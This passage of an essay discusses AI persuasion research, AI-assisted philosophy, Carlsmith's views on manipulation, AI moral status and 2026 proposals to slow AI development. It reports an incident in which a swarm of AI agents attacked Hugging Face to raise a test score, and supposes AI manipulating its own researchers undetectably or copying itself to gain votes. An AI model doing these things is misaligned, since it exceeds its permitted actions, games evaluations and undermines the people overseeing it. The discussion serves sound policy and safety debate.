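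The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen groups is a small sample, and the limit changed several things at once, so we can't be sure that the claims themselves persuaded people.

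More worryingly, people could hardly tell when a persuader was saying false things. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

If AI can persuade philosophers in the same way, their agreement may no longer be a sign of progress. Suppose we start out 50% confident that physicalism is true. Ordinary argument has a 60% chance of leading philosophers to converge on physicalism if it is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Seeing them converge should then raise our confidence to 75%. Now suppose that AI argues for physicalism so well that philosophers have a 90% chance of converging on it whether or not it is true. Their convergence is now more likely, but it should leave our confidence at 50%. The outcome depends on which side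 the AI takes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI companies could choose which positions their systems argue for.

The experiments don't show that this will happen in philosophy. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. People might talk to AI much more often than the participants did, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. AI also had a smaller lead over humans among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). Philosophers know their subject and are used to looking for weak premises. A stream of factual claims may also be less effective in a paper about philosophical zombies than in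 a debate about policy, because the paper contains few facts to look up.

Persuasion can also be good for us if what the persuader says is true. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Forethought's interview with Wei Dai also covered how much we should worry about AI "superpersuasion", which would be much stronger than a shift of a dozen points on a policy question.

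The most direct test would be to have an AI argue for physicalism to half of a group of philosophers and against it to the other half. If it persuaded both halves about equally, we should give little weight to its having convinced people. Researchers could also have it defend arguments with a known error, to see whether the philosophers caught the error or were persuaded anyway. They should ask the philosophers again several months later, since many who seemed persuaded might have returned to their earlier views.

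### Answers without understanding

So far the worry has been that AI will lead people to false views. But even if its answers were reliably true, we could still ask whether we should want to automate philosophy. Spiegel (2026) raises this question in the title of *Can we automate philosophy through AI? And should we want to?*

For some purposes we should accept a philosophical conclusion without following the argument, as a cook can when he stops boiling crabs alive. But most of the philosophers in the 2020 survey chose understanding as philosophy's most important aim. Ye and colleagues make a similar point about tools that save us the inconvenience of thinking. In philosophy, that inconvenience may be a deep puzzle that people want to reflect on.

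People may also think they understand something when they don't. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett describe this danger in science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). Scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They may think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. They may also assume that AI has no point of view, although it has absorbed the views of the people who wrote its training data and built it. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists could produce more but understand less.

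All of this could happen in philosophy. Someone who has read an AI's clear summary of the free will debate may feel she could defend compatibilism, until a student asks her why a person whose desires came from a brain tumour isn't free. If the summary listed six positions, she may also assume there are only six. In science, a failed experiment sometimes exposes an illusion of this kind, but a philosopher may never be asked the question that would expose hers.

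On the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2026), a teacher argues against letting an algorithm reduce recent articles to summaries. We don't yet know which of today's articles will matter in a few decades, and he thinks the only way to find out is to engage with them directly. Schwitzgebel likewise values a philosopher's own wording, even when it is clumsy. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that the better models seem rather good at grasping what we were trying to say. That would help a writer who already has a thought, but the model could also give her a sentence that is better than the thought she had.

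Philosophers already depend on one another to some extent. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, Lewis Ross, of the London School of Economics, borrows a distinction from Alison Hills. In *transmission*, I believe something because you told me, while in *propagation*, you give me an argument and I see its force for myself, as most readers of Gettier did. Propagation preserves understanding but takes much more effort, and Ross says many philosophy papers hardly propagate at all. Dai's tree of arguments would be too large to survey, so people would have to rely on transmission or ignore most of the tree.

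Ross thinks relying on transmission is sometimes fine. A philosopher shouldn't decide what makes actions right by asking a colleague, since another colleague would probably say something different. But people who share assumptions and methods can use one another's results. For example, a collective choice theorist can trust a competent colleague's proof from axioms they both accept. Ross describes this as a more efficient way for people to reach beliefs they could expect to reach anyway.

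By that standard, a utilitarian could reasonably ask AI to work out what her theory implies about organ donation if she had good evidence that it was competent at such work. She would be much less justified in letting it choose the theory, because another model, or the same model with different instructions, might choose differently. Ross's defence also doesn't cover a conclusion that no human could have reached, which is the kind of answer Chalmers hoped superintelligent beings might give us.

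AI could also give philosophers a source they all trust. Ross says that physicists can rely on a respected laboratory's published results, while philosophers are not generally disposed to accept what respected philosophers publish. If every philosopher trusted the same model, they could build on a shared set of results as scientists do. But a mistake in the model would then spread through the whole field, and their habit of distrusting one another would no longer protect them.

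Teachers and journals can check understanding more easily than truth. A week after people had studied a question with AI, they could ask them to state the best objection to their view and apply the view to a case they hadn't seen, this time without AI. If they did much worse than people who had worked alone, despite being just as confident, that would be the kind of illusion Messeri and Crockett describe.

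### Using AI to widen the debate

*Stop gatekeeping philosophy*, a post responding to worries about AI philosophy, argues that human philosophers can always discard what they don't like. It points out that we get ideas from nature without expecting trees to understand epistemology. Discarding works for a bad argument that someone recognises as bad, but it doesn't help with one that everyone finds convincing, or with an argument that a model never produced because raters disliked its conclusion.

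Still, philosophers can use AI against several of these distortions, and some already find it very useful. In a speech published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (2026), the speaker says he routinely uses it to clarify his views in theoretical philosophy and work out arguments. Wiblin's February 2026 interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill lists "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy" among its topics. These reports come from people who like the tools, so they are better evidence that AI can help an experienced philosopher than that it will help everyone.

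AI can argue for views that have few defenders. Only a small share of respondents to the PhilPapers surveys chose idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, so a graduate student may never meet an idealist. She could ask a model for the best case for idealism and then have it answer her objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasive AI might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, and it could also help an unpopular theory compete with popular ones. The student could check that the model isn't offering a weak version by showing its case to an idealist.

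AI can also search for papers that nobody cites, including papers in languages a philosopher can't read. Specialists could test this by listing good but neglected work in their area and counting how much of it a model finds without a hint. A model that returned only the most famous papers would make the neglect worse.

AI may be most useful for verbal disputes, where it could restate several hundred papers on free will without the word "free". Many of the authors are alive, so researchers could ask them whether the restatements of their own papers were fair. If most said yes and half the disagreements had disappeared, philosophers would have evidence that those disagreements were verbal, which they could check without first agreeing about free will.

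## Which philosophical questions AI makes urgent, and whether to slow down for them

An AI that advises people or acts for them has to apply disputed concepts such as honesty as soon as a new situation requires it. It can't take years, as philosophers can when they check whether an AI has restated their disputes about free will fairly. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems will therefore have to do a good deal of philosophy, sometimes where nobody can advise them. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but is giving his own views.

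### Old concepts in new situations

We learn a word like "honest" from ordinary cases and become less sure how to use it as the cases get stranger. Philosophers extend such concepts by working towards reflective equilibrium. AI developers face much the same problem, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalization, when they train a system on one range of situations and need it to act sensibly in others. For example, a developer can show a model thousands of honest and dishonest replies to customers, but the model may later have to bargain for its owner with ten thousand other AI systems at once and decide which of the owner's plans it can keep secret without being dishonest.

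Carlsmith expects this to matter for safety, because an AI that behaves well where it can do no harm must also behave well the first time it could do great harm. AI may also change the world so much that people will want its help working out how their laws and customs apply.

Carlsmith wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", the sort that humans would endorse after thinking about it carefully and at length. He doesn't require AI to do this philosophy *correctly*, because there may be no correct way. For example, our existing views about animals and medicine may not settle whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and careful people could extend those views in different directions. We might still care a great deal which direction an AI took, because we want it to extend our views as we would. If he is right, teaching ethics to an AI may be more like bringing someone up in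 a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics.

Carlsmith also thinks people can exaggerate how much philosophy AI safety requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, argued that we couldn't even build an AI that maximised the number of paperclips, because it would end up making borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and we didn't. Carlsmith replies that an AI that tries to be honest, without trying to maximise honesty, is less likely to encounter such cases. It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Borderline cases often matter less, too. For example, someone who values life may not much mind whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive.

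He says people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster, and that a mistake is catastrophic only if it puts us permanently on the wrong path.

### Why manipulation can't wait

Manipulation is his main example of a question on which AI could make such a mistake. We know that brainwashing is wrong, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. People get by with a rough idea of the difference between persuasion and manipulation because their power over one another is limited. A very capable AI might be able to predict how a person would respond to anything it could say.

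Suppose a woman asks an AI like this whether her elderly father should move in with her. The AI can predict that she will say yes if it mentions his loneliness first, and no if it mentions the cost first. Both points are true, and it has to start with one of them. To avoid manipulating her, the AI would need to know which order respects her ability to decide for herself, or whether it should say something else.

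Carlsmith explains why the AI can't always solve this problem by asking. The situation may be too complicated for a human to understand, or there may be no time. Asking may also raise the same problem again, because if the AI asks the woman which point she would like to hear first, its wording may determine her answer.

Carlsmith would like to leave the most delicate philosophical questions until we have trustworthy AI to help with them. Developers would first build AI that doesn't go rogue, then use it to study how to build AI that reasons more like we do. This order doesn't work for manipulation, because the AI helping with the research could already manipulate the researchers. They might never find out, since they would be relying on its advice about what counts as manipulation.

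The argument is strong if AI becomes that good at predicting people, but so far the evidence is much weaker. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect on people's opinions later faded. But those were single conversations with strangers, and an AI that had talked to someone every day for years would know them far better.

The question already affects how developers design chatbots. In his interview with Wiblin, Will MacAskill says that AI could nudge people in ways they would approve of if they thought about it. Wiblin points out that many people find this creepy, especially if the values behind the nudge come from someone they disagree with. MacAskill would therefore limit the nudges to broad aims that hardly anyone disputes. This limit doesn't address the methods an AI might use. If an AI frightened a user into being kinder to her brother, she might be glad of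 the result and still object to the method.

### Being able to do it and being disposed to

Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. A con artist may know exactly what counts as manipulation and still manipulate people. Carlsmith expects the capability to come eventually, because an AI that was better than humans at everything would also be better at working out what humans would endorse. But the timing matters, since people will want the capability in the earlier systems that help with safety research.

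He worries more about disposition, because an AI might know how we would extend a concept and still extend it differently. The match doesn't have to be exact. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and so could an AI with a third. But small differences have larger effects when a concept is hard to apply, as it is in many dilemmas about manipulation.

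This disposition is hard to train because it is hard to check. Developers can grade an AI's forecasts once the events have happened. In ethics, they can find out what people come to agree on, but Carlsmith points out that this doesn't tell them whether the agreement is right.

Researchers could still try to tell the two failures apart. They might ask an AI to predict what a group of people would say about a difficult case after discussing it for a week, then put the AI in the same situation without mentioning the prediction. If it predicted the group's verdict correctly but acted differently, it would have the capability without the disposition. A week's discussion is a poor substitute for long reflection, but it would at least give researchers a verdict to compare with the AI's prediction and behavior.

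Carlsmith suggests training AI on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially from people who had to extend a principle to an actual case. A hospital ethicist's notes on a real patient might be more useful for this than most journal articles. Carlsmith would also let AI systems reflect on their own values in a contained setting, and perhaps even modify themselves, to see what values they end up with. Researchers could learn this way that a system's values drift when it reflects, but they would find it harder to judge whether the drift was bad, because people's values also change when they reflect.

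### An objective answer, or ours?

Other people want AI to look for the truth about ethics. According to Forethought's summary of its interview with Matthew Adelstein, he would rather tell AI to do what is objectively good than to do what humans would want on reflection, and he expects the two to converge. If they do, the choice between the two instructions hardly matters.

If human reflection doesn't converge on what is objectively good, telling an AI to follow either one could go badly wrong. Suppose the suffering of insects matters enormously, but humans would never care about it, however long they reflected. An AI that followed human reflection would ignore that suffering forever. If instead there are no moral facts, an AI told to do what is objectively good would have nothing to find, and its conclusions would depend on whatever its training had instilled. Philosophers are divided about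 whether there are moral facts, so neither possibility is far-fetched.

Carlsmith's standard makes sense in both cases. If there are moral facts and careful human reflection tends to find them, an AI that reasons as we would on reflection should tend to find them too. But the standard leaves open whose reflection counts. Carlsmith compares this with the question of whom an AI should be aligned with, and takes no stand on either, except to assume that the answer is some human or group of humans.

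A pig farmer and a Jain, whose religion forbids harming animals, could think for years about medical experiments on animals and still disagree. An AI adviser could help each of them live by their own conclusions. But a country's law on these experiments has to be the same for both, so if an AI drafts the law, someone must decide how it should combine their views.

MacAskill told Wiblin that any single person or group in charge would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflecting. He pointed out that people who have gained total power have often been unusually cruel, and are less likely to reflect well without equals to argue with. He would aim for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could steer towards a good future, without choosing that future now. He compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which settled how people would make decisions but left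 most of the decisions open.

The analogy is also a warning, because the Convention's delegates made a bad decision about whose views counted before they designed a procedure for combining views. The Constitution they wrote barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and almost no enslaved people had a say in it.

### Which mistakes people could correct

A question's urgency depends largely on whether people could correct a wrong answer later. The question of manipulation is the most urgent of those that Carlsmith and others raise, because getting it wrong can keep people from noticing the error. Someone an AI has manipulated may sincerely approve of what it did. The question has also already arisen, since Wiblin says hundreds of millions of people ask AI about personal matters such as therapy, politics and how to treat others.

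Society could only partly correct a mistake about whether AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, because nobody can undo past suffering. If companies ran a million copies of a conscious and miserable system for ten years before anyone realised, the copies would have endured ten million years of misery in total.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect commercial pressure to obscure whether AI systems are conscious. Customers will want companions that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do, and owners will want systems that say they are happy to serve. An AI's statements about its experiences may then be better evidence of how it was trained than of what it experiences. Even if we knew which systems were conscious, we would still have to decide what counts as death for a system that can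 split into several copies and restart from a saved one.

An error in the other direction might be harder to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every copy of an AI system had a vote, most political power would go to the systems that copied themselves fastest. One system that made 60 million copies could outvote a country of 50 million people, and could then block any attempt to take the vote away. We therefore need answers quite soon, and they should be ones we can change. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a right for AI systems to be switched off at their own request, which would be much easier to withdraw than a right to vote.

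Mistakes in decision theory, the study of rational choice, are often correctable. If an AI agent bargains badly, its owner loses some money and replaces it. Carlsmith worries about larger conflicts and negotiations, where a mistake could be catastrophic. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that advanced AI may let governments make commitments that nobody can revoke. Suppose two countries want the same region of the Moon. Each thinks that if it commits first to fighting for 70%, the other will accept 30% to avoid a war. If both have their AI systems make this commitment at about the same time, neither can back down.

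The two governments could prevent this without solving Newcomb's problem by agreeing not to let AI make irrevocable commitments. That would give philosophers more time to work out when such commitments are rational. Fixing a bad theory of rational choice is therefore urgent only when people are about to act on it in a way they can't undo.

Wrong decisions about settling space could be the most permanent of all. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people could reach about 10 billion galaxies. Sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think settled star systems may be easy to defend, so whoever arrived first might keep them indefinitely.

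But this question can wait longer than the others, provided nobody launches a probe. Reaching most of those galaxies would take 30 billion years, so a delay of 20 years would lengthen the journey by less than one part in a billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. That agreement is more urgent than the philosophy, because they expected governments to reach major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last significant one had remained almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

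Rivals are also more likely to agree while none of them knows who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with a 20% chance of controlling everything would prefer a guaranteed 20% share, but a country that has already won has no reason to share.

### Philosophy with a deadline

The stakes are probably highest in space, so importance alone is a poor guide to what philosophers should work on first. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage headed "Philosophy with a deadline". *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, explains that he thinks of a discovery as making information arrive earlier. If a mathematician proves a theorem that someone else would have proved ten years later, people gain ten years of knowing it. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, knowing the answer earlier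 is worth little, and later people or machines will probably be better at finding it. Bostrom quotes a colleague who said that a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. He recommends working on questions where an early answer matters.

One reader in the group disagreed completely. The reader argued that the hardest questions in Bostrom's book are philosophical ones about value, and that a world dictator who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction should slow down all of science until philosophy catches up. This is closer to Bostrom's view than it sounds, because some philosophical questions have deadlines too. We need to know what counts as manipulation before superintelligence arrives, though we can leave the question of whether numbers exist until afterward. Postponing a question also works only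 if later AI is good at philosophy, which Wei Dai doubts.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposes a much longer wait. He imagines that once humanity has secured its long-term potential, people could take their time to consider which future would be best. He calls this the Long Reflection in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes in *For A Deep Reflection*. *Quotes about the long reflection*, a forum post, traces the idea to informal remarks by MacAskill and others in 2018 and describes a period that could last thousands of years. It would come before irreversible steps such as spreading to the stars.

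Ord puts safety before reflection, so his proposal is mainly a reason to delay irreversible decisions once AI is safe, and only indirectly a reason to slow AI down today. Its greatest difficulty is enforcement, because an organisation that could stop every country and company from launching a probe for a thousand years would itself be very hard to remove, and might lock in its own views. AI could shorten the wait by doing a thousand years of thinking in a year, but people would still need time to understand the conclusions and decide whether to accept them.

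MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should plan on having much less time. They argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy later wrote that he and the other negotiators would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the problem to technology advancing at its usual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

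MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring the largest speedups in fields that advance by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics. Philosophy also relies on reasoning, so it should do well, though philosophers usually can't check their results as mathematicians can. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall, but they recommend preparing now for problems that will arise before superintelligence can help, or for which the best opportunities will have passed by then. For instance, developers could work out what an AI should do if the President gave it an order that seemed to conflict with the Constitution, and how sure it should be before refusing.

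Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably requires the right answers about consciousness, decision theory and the nature of morality. But he denies that we need those answers now, or even need to know how to find them. He writes that "we need to take the next few steps well" without knowing the whole path, and that this has always been our situation.

It can be hard to choose the next step well without some idea of where it will eventually lead. Giving a vote to every copy of an AI, for example, might seem like a small step at the time. Still, we can often tell that a step is irreversible before we can tell whether it is right, so people could follow Carlsmith's advice by taking reversible steps quickly and putting off irreversible ones.

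### How much philosophy a halt would buy

Suppose AI makes technology advance ten times as fast as usual for a decade, and philosophy three times as fast. People then have 100 years' worth of new technology and 30 years' worth of new philosophy. If they halt technology for two years and philosophy continues at the same speed, they get another six years' worth of philosophy, or 36 in all. For philosophy to catch up with technology, the halt would have to last more than 23 years.

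A two-year halt would produce six years' worth of philosophy only if AI kept helping philosophers during it. If the halt began before AI had sped philosophy up, it would produce only two years' worth. Better tools could also replace the halt. If philosophy advanced 3.6 times as fast as usual instead of three times, it would reach 36 years' worth within the original decade, the same total as with the halt.

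But there is no obvious reason the two totals should match. A "year's worth" of philosophy or technology is just what people used to achieve in a year, and nobody chose those speeds to suit each other. If philosophy was already too slow before AI, speeding up both equally would leave it too slow. Some technology also needs hardly any new philosophy. A century's worth of better cancer drugs might raise fewer new moral questions than a single machine that could copy a human mind.

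A philosophical question needs to be answered before the decision that depends on it. Suppose philosophers need 12 years at their usual speed to understand manipulation well enough, and AI that can manipulate almost anyone is two years away. Working three times as fast, they will have done half the work by then, and a two-year halt in AI development would give them time to finish. If they need 60 years at their usual speed, the same halt would leave them almost as unprepared as before.

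People can also delay one decision and let everything else continue. At the same speed, a 20-year ban on settlement probes would allow 60 years' worth of philosophy about space without delaying any new drugs.

A general halt would do far more harm. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if a two-year halt delayed treatments that would have prevented even one in ten of those deaths, about 12 million people would die because of it.

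Amodei also fears that if democracies don't build AI, authoritarian governments will. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that new technology can protect people, for example by killing airborne germs with ultraviolet light. A halt would delay those protections too, and philosophers might not use the extra time well. When Dai looked for people working on metaphilosophy, he found hardly any, although nothing was stopping people from working on it.

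Someone who favors a halt can reply that these costs are temporary, while adopting the wrong values could be permanent. If a permanent mistake would lose most of the future's potential value, then even a small reduction in the chance of one could justify a large delay, provided the delay produces that reduction. Six more years of philosophy could plausibly help answer questions about manipulation, which philosophers have studied little. It is much less likely to settle the basis of morality, which they have disputed for more than two thousand years.

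### What the 2026 calls to slow down are about

In 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for slower progress, though not mainly for philosophical reasons. In June, Amodei worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions couldn't keep up with AI. He compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

The following month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then said developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", said people had to coordinate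 a slowdown to survive.

In September, Amodei said he had changed his mind about the pace of AI because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he hoped they would run their operations better, align AI with human values, study what happens inside the models, and test them more.

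These reasons concern safety and security. By Carlsmith's standard they don't need difficult philosophy, since nobody has to analyse a concept to see that agents shouldn't attack companies they were never asked to attack. Amodei comes closest to a philosophical reason when he says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would allow more time for public deliberation. The public would presumably discuss the moral status of AI and who should control it, but a year or two would be too short for a Long Reflection.

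In November, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he instead proposed legislation that would, among other things, limit how fast AI can improve itself. For example, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

The researcher Eli Lifland thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, he says that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, especially with China. His reason is also safety, since he doubts that anyone is only a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

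Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If philosophy were advancing at three times its usual speed, the longer delay would allow ten to fifteen months' worth of extra progress. That is too little to close a 70-year gap, but it might be enough to finish a good study of how chatbots influence their users.

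Amodei says he saw little sense in pausing AI in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Philosophers who want a slowdown should have to answer the same question. Their best answer is probably Carlsmith's research on manipulation, because he can describe work that people could start now and explain why it can't wait for better AI. A slowdown for safety would allow time for this research if developers counted it as part of alignment, as Carlsmith does.
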